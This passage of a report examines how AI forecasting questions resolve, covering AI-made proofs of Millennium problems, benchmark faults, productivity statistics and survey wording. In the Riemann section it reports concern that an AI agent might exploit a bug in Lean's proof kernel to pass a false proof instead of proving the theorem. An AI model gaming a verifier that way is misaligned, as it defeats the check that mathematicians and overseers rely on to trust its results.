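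The dispute could also affect the prize. Clay pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it can include in the award the people who published them, who might include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If it cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may award no prize for the problem, even if the proof is correct. If new information then emerges, it must wait another two years before reconsidering.

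*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. That intention matters less than whether the proof is published, because the Clay Mathematics Institute takes no claims from anyone, and the two-year wait begins when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof. If nobody takes the proof through a journal, the wait may never begin. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried".

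### Half of Yang–Mills

On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof.

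The other half of the Millennium problem, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. That half was still open in late November. Clay considers only complete solutions, so the October proof cannot win the prize alone, but it could later count under LEAP's wording. If a person proved the mass gap in 2028 without AI, five specialists would have to decide whether the October existence proof amounted to substantial assistance, and they would have good reason to say yes.

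### A proof that computers have read and people have not

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, gives the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, released without a paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

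A day later, volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

1. **The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis.** Mathlib already contained a version that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
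3. **It proves that statement and no other.** The volunteers isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted it.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted these four criteria only eight days before the release (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge's code could have failed any of them while looking like a success. For instance, it could have validly proved a slightly different theorem, or relied on an extra assumption somewhere in its millions of lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) rules out the extra assumption by confirming that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

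The fourth criterion had become more pressing during 2026. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one rather than do the harder work of finding a proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this without being asked, but he still wrote a formally verified checker, which the volunteers used on the Riemann proof.

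Correctness was therefore settled in about a day, but human understanding may take years. On December 4 the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It made no ruling on a prize. It conceded that the institute's rules date from when formal verification was far less developed, but defended their principles, which cover both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

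This caution makes sense for Clay, which founded the prizes to encourage people to understand mathematics more deeply. A proof that nobody can explain does not yet do much for that aim. But a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do learns almost nothing from waiting. The wait may also be long, since no ordinary team of referees can read 250,000 pages. A journal would probably have to wait for others to simplify the proof. Alpöge expects them to simplify it enormously, perhaps very soon.

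The human contribution is clearer here than for Navier–Stokes, because Alpöge described it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He wrote that, at his direction, he and Claude worked to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided them to the right analogous situation. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So an expert chose the direction over months of work, and the AI supplied much of what made it succeed.

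### One event, several questions

Metaculus and Manifold also had questions about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work by itself and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. An older Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), is about whether an AI or a human will solve the next problem. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* has the most detailed conditions on autonomy. The last column of the table applies each question's wording to the events of 2026 and does not report official rulings.

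| Question | Forecast before the proofs | Evidence needed | AI's part | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by 2027 | Median expert 10%, Mayland 2% (2025) | Clay's recognition | Solves or substantially assists | Almost certainly "no" |
| LEAP, by 2030 | Median expert 20%, Mayland 40% (2025) | Clay's recognition | Solves or substantially assists | Waiting for a journal, then Clay |
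| Metaculus | Median December 2035 (June 2026) | Peer-reviewed journal | Operates independently | Waiting for a journal |
| isinlor | 38% (November 2025) | Depends on the meaning of "solved" | Solves the next problem | "Yes" on a plain reading, otherwise waiting |
| Manifold | 31% (July 2025) | Peer-reviewed paper or accepted Clay submission | Produces the whole argument, with no new human insights | Waiting for a journal, and ambiguous about training data |

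Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the wording of the questions rather than from differing opinions about AI. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2031 for the next solution of a Millennium Prize Problem by anyone, and June 2035 for an independent AI solution published in a journal. The gap of nearly four years partly reflects the chance that people would solve a problem first, the chance that the AI would need human help, and the time needed for peer review, so 2035 is not simply a forecast of when AI would solve one. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, and only 20 people forecast the later date.

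How the questions that require autonomy resolve depends on the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge's guidance seems to rule out the Riemann proof, at least for Manifold, where people may add "no new mathematical insights". OpenAI's 10,000 agents look much more independent. However, Manifold limits human help to a few activities, including "curating publicly available training data", and Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were private. OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data from their Codex sessions helped to train the model. If it did, a strict reading of the market's conditions might exclude the Navier–Stokes proof. The market's creator was probably thinking of someone giving the AI an unpublished solution, which is very different from what OpenAI describes, so a lenient reading seems fairer.

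Manifold's conditions have other gaps. They allow "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, but the institute accepts no submissions, so journal publication is the only route. They also require a qualifying proof to be public before 2030. OpenAI's proof has been public since September 2026, but it is unclear whether it would meet the deadline if a journal published it in 2031.

The older Metaculus question is the closest to resolving "yes", because the next problem to be solved was Navier–Stokes, and AI solved it. If "solved" means recognized by Clay, the question can't resolve yet, and the order could change because Clay might recognize a proof of the Riemann hypothesis first. Whoever resolves the question would then have to decide whether a proof by Alpöge and Claude counts as "by AI". The question isn't due to resolve until the end of 2034, so there is plenty of time for this.

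LEAP's question for 2030 may produce the strangest result. For a "yes", a qualifying outlet must publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028. Clay must also finish its work within two years of the earliest date its rules allow for a proof published in 2026. If Clay took as long as it did with its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, the wait would last until at least 2033. If the question resolves "no", Mayland's 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the median expert's 20% gets 0.04 (lower is better), so the people who expected less from AI will look more accurate. If it resolves "yes", Mayland's score is 0.36 and the median expert's is 0.64.

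Clay's recognition would not settle everything either. If Clay credits a human solver, LEAP's five specialists have to decide whether the result "could not have been produced without the AI". For Navier–Stokes, that could mean ever or only by 2026. Clay's September statement mentions recent breakthroughs that had already raised hopes of a solution, and the forcing idea was human, so a specialist could believe that people would have solved the problem without AI by 2035. The test is easier to pass if it means "by 2026", especially since Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied on AI too.

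Separate questions about each part would be better. A question such as "Will independent checkers accept a formal proof of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2030?" would have resolved on November 21, 2026. Other questions could cover the prize and how much people contributed. Each would get a different probability, so readers could see whether a forecaster doubted the AI, the journals or the institute.

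### Choosing the problems in advance

Deciding that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new and important wouldn't require a panel, but novelty and importance are easy to misjudge in less famous results. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions in existing papers. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The answers were correct and finding them was useful, but they were not new.

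Importance is harder to judge after the event, partly because AI companies can choose which successes to publicize. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. That is an impressive number, but it does not show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, or whether mathematicians cared about the ones it solved.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which is separate from Epoch's benchmark of problems with known answers, fixes its list of problems in advance. Mathematicians contribute problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve, and they grade beforehand how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough. When an AI solves one, nobody can then inflate its importance or dismiss it as trivial. A fixed list also shows what a model couldn't solve. If a model solves six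 of 20 problems, all in the lowest grade, that result is much more informative than a press release announcing six solved problems.

The Millennium Prize Problems work the same way on a smaller scale, because Clay chose them in 2000 without considering which would suit AI. OpenAI's September effort attempted all six open problems and solved one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann proof matters more than earlier ones because the problem was chosen in advance. Until November, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but Riemann was the problem people had most often named beforehand.

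Grading problems in advance has drawbacks. The grades reflect what mathematicians value before they have seen a solution, and a dull problem may turn out to need a method that opens up a field. Epoch also wants answers that a computer program can check, which favors problems that ask for a particular object or procedure. A new theory that reorganizes a subject would be a major discovery, but it is hard to write a program that recognizes one.

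### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Outside mathematics, correctness takes years to establish and is never certain. A proof checker accepts or rejects an argument, while a clinical trial gives evidence that a drug works. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a one-in-40 chance of appearing to help in a trial. The chance that it appears to help in two independent trials is about one in 1,600, which is the main reason regulators have traditionally wanted two. By the time the trials finish, the AI that proposed the drug is many years out of date.

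Autonomy is the bigger problem, because "discovering" a drug combines several jobs. Someone has to choose a biological target, find a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and decide which patients might benefit. AI can do any one of these while people do the rest, as three well-known cases show:

- **Baricitinib** was already on sale for arthritis when the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify it as a possible treatment for COVID-19 in early 2020. US regulators authorized that use in November. AI found a new purpose for an old drug.
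- **Zasocitinib**, a psoriasis drug, acts on a target that researchers already knew. Its developers found the molecule with the help of physics simulations and some machine learning.
- **Rentosertib**, for a disease that scars the lungs, has the strongest claim. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to generate the molecule.

A broad definition includes all three, and a strict one includes only rentosertib. The choice of definition affects factual claims as well as forecasts. Zasocitinib's Phase III trials began in 2023, so if it counts as AI-discovered, the LEAP panelist who knew of no AI-discovered drug in Phase III in 2025 was mistaken.

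LEAP's restriction to AI methods from after 2022 seems to exclude every drug on the list, including rentosertib, which was already in human trials in 2022. The cutoff usefully keeps decades of ordinary computational chemistry out of the total. But forecasters cannot start from the drugs that newspapers call AI-discovered, and the first few successes the public hears about may not count.

Hardly any drug would pass LEAP's test from mathematics, which is whether it "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Chemists find new drugs every year without AI, and given enough time they could probably have found most of the molecules that AI proposes. Companies hope that AI will find good drugs more often, sooner or more cheaply, and we can't tell from a single drug whether it does.

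Comparing success rates could show whether AI-designed drug candidates do better than ordinary ones. Suppose 30% of ordinary candidates pass Phase II and 45% of AI-designed ones do. With 20 candidates in each group, that is six successes against nine, a difference of about one standard error, which luck could easily produce. With 200 in each group, it is 60 against 90, a difference of a little over three standard errors, which is hard to explain by luck. But AI companies might have chosen easier diseases, so a fair comparison would have to match the candidates by disease and by how well researchers already understood the target.

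## Deciding outcomes by benchmarks, statistics and votes

Most AI forecasting questions are about a benchmark score, an economic statistic or the verdict of a panel, rather than proofs or drugs. These outcomes are harder to settle than they sound, because benchmarks contain mistakes, statistics depend on what people choose to count, and a vote shows only what the voters think.

### Which version of the benchmark?

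In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The corrections were therefore more likely to upset a forecast of a particular score than a forecast of which model would lead.

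LEAP had already decided that if Epoch changed the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute would have models tested on the original set from April 2025. This rule protects forecasters from a change in difficulty, but it also keeps the mistakes in the test. LEAP's question covers Tiers 1 to 3, where Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems. If the official answers to all 128 were wrong, a model that solved all 300 problems correctly would score 57%. The median expert's forecast of 75% for 2030 would then be too high however good AI became.

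The real ceiling is probably higher, because some errors may not have affected the answer, and a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author. Even so, the 94% that models had reached by September 2026 is presumably a score on the corrected version, whereas the experts forecast scores on the original.

Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* has the opposite rule. If Epoch releases an updated version of the benchmark with comparable difficulty, the market resolves on that version. Either rule can work, but forecasters need to know which one applies.

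Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks, all of which an older OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and in others they checked for whole features that the description left out.

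That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that did everything the descriptions asked for but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score only about 84%. The median one-year forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, which is above that ceiling, so the forecasters were probably wrong partly because they trusted the benchmark.

A model could score above that ceiling if its training data included the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini could do so from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. It is hard to say whether leaked answers raised the scores more than bad tests lowered them.

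OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some faults make a task easier, such as tests that check too little and let an incomplete repair pass, so a model can score 80% even when 30% of the tasks are broken.

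Benchmarks can be revised or abandoned before the forecasting questions that depend on them are resolved. LEAP asked panelists to compare models with published weights to models with private weights, using average scores on four tests: FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, FrontierMath Tier 4, SWE-bench Verified and the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Within a year, Epoch had revised both FrontierMath sets and OpenAI had given up on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, and it significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not mean a better model.

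### Tools, budgets and unreleased models

In Epoch's FrontierMath test, a model can run Python code but can use at most a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem, and it must submit an answer after 660,000. A model that would need two million tokens to solve a problem therefore gets no credit for it. LEAP relies on Epoch's scores, so these limits are in effect part of its question.

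Manifold's market has a cost limit instead. The AI may use any tools that give it no unfair advantage over people, but its computing must not cost more than paying people to reach the same score. Suppose ten problems would cost $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000 for people to solve, and an AI solves four. Under the rules, its budget is the total cost of the four cheapest problems, $10,000, plus $4,000, the highest cost among those four, for each of the six unsolved problems. The total is $34,000, and a more expensive run doesn't count.

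The market also excludes scores obtained by grading several answers to each problem and keeping the best. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). When GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems, a trader noted that the figure for "best of all models" was 42%, apparently counting every problem that any model had solved. The market's 40% boundary lies between those figures, so a looser rule would have changed the outcome if the year had ended then.

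Unreleased models also create ambiguity. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with an internal model unavailable to the public. A company's own figure for such a model might count if a question is about the highest reported score, but not if only Epoch's tests count. Epoch could test the model only if the company gave it access. The resolver of Manifold's market, Eli Lifland, can include a model that came out in 2026 but was tested later. That is sensible because evaluations take time, but the result could then depend on one person's judgment.

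OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Both LEAP and the market allow for lowering or rejecting a score if a model has trained on the test, but neither has a rule for how much to lower it.

### Where in the production chain to measure

If someone had asked in 2022 whether AI tools would double programmers' output by 2026, the answer would depend on what counts as output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table gives its estimates of how much each measure of output rose after developers adopted three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

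| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Output more than doubled by the first four measures and didn't by the last two. All six describe the same developers.

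Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The study isn't an experiment, so some developers may have adopted a tool just as they were getting busier anyway. To check for this, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

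Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% estimate for releases therefore comes from the two earlier generations of tools.

The gains shrink along the chain because people still have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is:

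output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A forecaster who extrapolated from lines of code would badly overestimate how much software reaches users, unless AI also took over the later stages.

More software releases don't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. AI may still have had an effect on software that these data miss. They leave out the programs that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings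 and downloads.

### Assisted hours and credit for growth

LEAP's question about work hours will resolve based on a later round of a survey associated with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or on a similar study selected by a panel of experts. In the survey, employees report how much they use generative AI. The first version, by Bick, Blandin and a colleague, gave only a range of 1% to 5% of all work hours. If the final source also gives a range, someone will have to choose a point within it, as Murphy and colleagues did when they used a midpoint for their baseline.

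The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI-assisted hours rose from 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours that AI saved, by workers' own estimates, rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. The first figure grew by 54% and the second by 38%, so a forecast that AI's contribution to work would grow by at least half would be right by the first measure and wrong by the second.

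The survey is much less reliable for small groups. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, the share of scientists' work hours assisted by AI went from 3.2% to 6.1%, then to 12.7% and back to 10.1% in successive quarters. Scientists are unlikely to have doubled their use of AI twice in six months and then cut it by a fifth. A question about whether the share would exceed 12% might resolve "yes" in one quarter and "no" in the next without any real change in use.

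Researchers could use AI companies' logs instead of surveying workers, but logs measure something different. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that measures based on chat logs classify too many conversations as generic activities common to many occupations.

Assisted hours are also a poor measure of full automation. Suppose people work 100 hours and use AI in ten of them. If AI then takes over those ten hours completely, people work 90 hours without AI, and the assisted share falls from 10% to zero.

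It is even harder to say how much economic growth is due to AI. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who estimated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. But Furman credited the AI boom with about half of GDP growth, after allowing for how the rest of the economy would have adjusted without it. Presumably some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other industries. A forecast that AI would drive most of US growth in that period looks clearly right by the first figure and too close to call by the second. Neither figure measures how useful AI was, because building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody uses it.

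Job statistics depend on categories too. LEAP's question about white-collar employment tracks six occupations, with software developers making up 37% of the jobs. LEAP puts customer service representatives in its service-sector group, although chatbots can do much of their work. If AI replaced millions of them, LEAP's measure of white-collar employment would not change.

### A vote that looked like a probability

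LEAP's first survey used scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, like those in the economists' survey. Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues at first reported these figures as probabilities, as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

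Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, first criticized the survey for offering no scenario to someone who expected hardly any progress, since even the slow scenario assumes a substantial amount. One of LEAP's authors replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match for a world with so little progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard answered that three ambitious scenarios could still pull people's forecasts upward. The LEAP author agreed that the paper should have included the words "best matching".

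Bouchard's later and more damaging objection was that the panelists had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election may be 80% or 90%. The institute changed the text after titotal, another forum user, took up the argument with it. By December 2, 2025, the paper said that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP's panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 28% for slow progress is likewise an expected share of votes, although people often read it as the chance that AI levels off.

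titotal's example shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist is 90% sure that the panel will say so. If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid". The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%.

The answer is well above 23% because slower progress is much more likely, so the panel has many more chances to say "rapid" wrongly than rightly. The panel's AGI forecast also has this form, since it is about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists.

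LEAP's scenario question was different again, because it was about how many panelists would choose "rapid". Suppose there are 57 panelists, and our panelist expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The best single answer depends on how LEAP scores it. Murphy and colleagues use squared error for questions like this, which rewards giving the average:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37%.

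If the penalty were simply the size of the error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 13 panelists, or 23%. (titotal gives 35% and 20%, which are slightly too low.) The same person can therefore give all of these answers without any inconsistency:

| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to say that progress was rapid? | 36% |
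| What share of panelists will say so, scored by squared error? | 37% |
| What share of panelists will say so, scored by absolute error? | 23% |

The match between the first and last rows is a coincidence.

Readers can't convert the published 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how panelists expect each other to vote. With titotal's panel and squared error, an answer of 23% would mean almost no chance of rapid progress, because 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" even if it didn't happen. If panelists expected everyone to vote correctly, 23% would mean a 23% chance. If they expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it happened and 5% to choose it when it didn't, 23% would mean a 33% chance.

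Bouchard made the same point with the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. The volcanologists will all agree, so Bouchard thought that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%, and someone who saw a 49% chance should answer 0%. Those are the best answers if forecasts are scored by absolute error. Under squared error, the best answers are 51% and 49%, so LEAP's method does recover people's probabilities if the panel is unanimous and always right. But AI experts are much less likely than volcanologists to agree on what has happened, and few people will work out the best answer under a scoring rule in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

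### Why the institute asked for a vote

The institute wanted a question it could score. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, also argued that the question separates panelists' own opinions from their forecasts of how the others will vote. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens provides no information about AI by saying so. That panelist may still be able to predict the panel's vote, and LEAP can reward an accurate forecast.

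titotal replied that a single answer can't separate the two. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will judge it correctly. Someone else may give the same answer because they think the panel will vote at random. The panel's membership may also have changed by 2030, so forecasters have to guess who will be voting.

Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence. This is fair, since the disputed question was one of 18 and most of the others can be settled from ordinary sources. But many readers wanted to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is, and a question that LEAP could never score would have been more useful for that.

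### Fallback rules and paired questions

LEAP usually names a source and a fallback. For driverless taxis, the source is the companies' reports, and if those aren't good enough, the institute will consult at least three specialists from outside the panel. The fallback is much better than having no plan, but it mostly settles who will decide, and two groups of specialists could still reach different answers.

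If no outside source is available, Murphy and colleagues may ask the panel for a "nowcast", an estimate of the quantity's current value. The institute plans to reward honest estimates, and earlier research found that pooled estimates of this kind were accurate in hindsight. But some panelists would still be judging their own forecasts. If the survey of work hours ended in 2029, for example, the people who had forecast 18% for 2030 would help decide whether 18% was right.

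Careful design can prevent some flaws in benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, each of which an AI must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. No model can have memorized a solution that nobody had found, and the benchmark doesn't need an answer key, which could contain errors, because Lean checks the proofs. Someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly, and the set will lose its value as people publish solutions.

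For votes, titotal suggests asking several questions together: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid. This would give readers the experts' own opinions and let LEAP score at least the forecast of the most common answer. The last question would be harder to score than titotal suggests, because someone would first have to decide whether progress had been rapid. Extra questions also take time to answer, and the scenario question was already more than three pages long.

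Pairing is easier for benchmarks and statistics. A forecaster could give one number for the original FrontierMath and another for whichever version Epoch currently recommends, or one for commits and another for releases. If the two results differ, readers can see how much of the forecasting error came from the choice of measure.

### Letting AI write and settle the questions

Writing careful questions is slow, but AI can now do much of the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had them write questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. Other agents checked whether each draft was ambiguous and whether an agent could resolve it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

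In January 2026, three agents independently resolved each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a different model broke those ties. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. Three of these should have been annulled because the data weren't available, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The agents had resolved four of the 100 incorrectly, including two they should have annulled.

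From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. They compare the first figure favorably with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. But they checked only 100 questions, and their estimate of their own annulment rate ranges from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions also judged 8% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

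An error rate of 5% is tolerable for some purposes. Two of the 100 questions had the wrong yes-or-no answer, so a perfect forecaster who gave only 0% and 100% would get a Brier score of 0.02 across all 100 instead of zero. The two best AI forecasters in the study scored 0.134 and 0.149, a gap slightly smaller than that error. But the wrong answers affect every forecaster, so they distort comparisons less than they distort the scores themselves.

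Long-range AI milestones are a harder test. All these questions resolved within about three months, and none of the 12 main topics was AI. Agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and with confirming that an obscure event had not happened. An agent that finds no news of an attack on Greenland can safely conclude that there wasn't one, but a similar search can't rule out that an AI-discovered drug has entered Phase III, because a small company may have started a trial that hardly anyone reported.

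## What early milestones say about later ones

Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in six years and to assist with half of all US work hours in 15 years. AI then solves the problem after two years. If AI as a whole is progressing three times as fast as the forecaster thought, the work milestone will come in 2029. If the forecaster was wrong only about mathematics, the work milestone will still come in 2039.

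There is evidence both for and against treating early milestones as a guide to later ones. AI wrote the simple programs in AI Impacts' 2023 survey slightly earlier than researchers expected and solved the famous open problem more than 20 years earlier, so anyone who took the first success as a sign that the second would also come early would have been right. AI Futures Project reasons this way when it adjusts its forecast dates to how well events keep pace with *AI 2027*. But AI apparently still can't wire a house, and its use at work has grown slowly. The uneven results of Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are also hard to explain if AI progresses at the same speed in every area.

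Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra saw no need to "mechanically" raise the odds of extreme milestones just because easier ones had come early. One extreme milestone is when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human technical staff than give up its AI agents.

### If it happens, and if it doesn't

A conditional question makes the link between two milestones explicit. It asks how likely the later event is if the nearer one happens, and how likely it is if the nearer one doesn't. The two answers have to average out to what the forecaster believes now:

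P(later) = P(nearer) × P(later, if nearer happens) + P(no nearer) × P(later, if it doesn't).

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will assist with half of work hours by 2035 and a 20% chance that it will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. They think a solution by 2030 would raise the first figure to 50%. The lack of one should then lower it to 25%, because 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 25% = 30%. A solution would therefore raise their forecast by 20 percentage points, while the lack of one would lower it by only 5.

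Reaching a milestone that everyone expects changes forecasts of later ones much less. If the person had given the solution an 80% chance, the same 30% forecast might split into 35% with a solution and 10% without one. AI's failure to solve a problem would then change the forecast more than a solution would.

The jump from 30% to 50% implies that a solution is 2.3 times as likely in a world on its way to heavy AI use at work (33%) as in a world that isn't (14%). That ratio may be too high, since a company can prove theorems with a model that hardly any office uses. If a solution were equally likely in both worlds, it shouldn't change the forecast for AI use at work.

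A conditional forecast doesn't imply that one event causes the other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of AI regulation in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. New rules might make AI safer, but a forecaster who learns that a government has passed them could reasonably become more worried, because something alarming may have prompted the government to act.

### Which events would tell forecasters the most

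In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability considerably.

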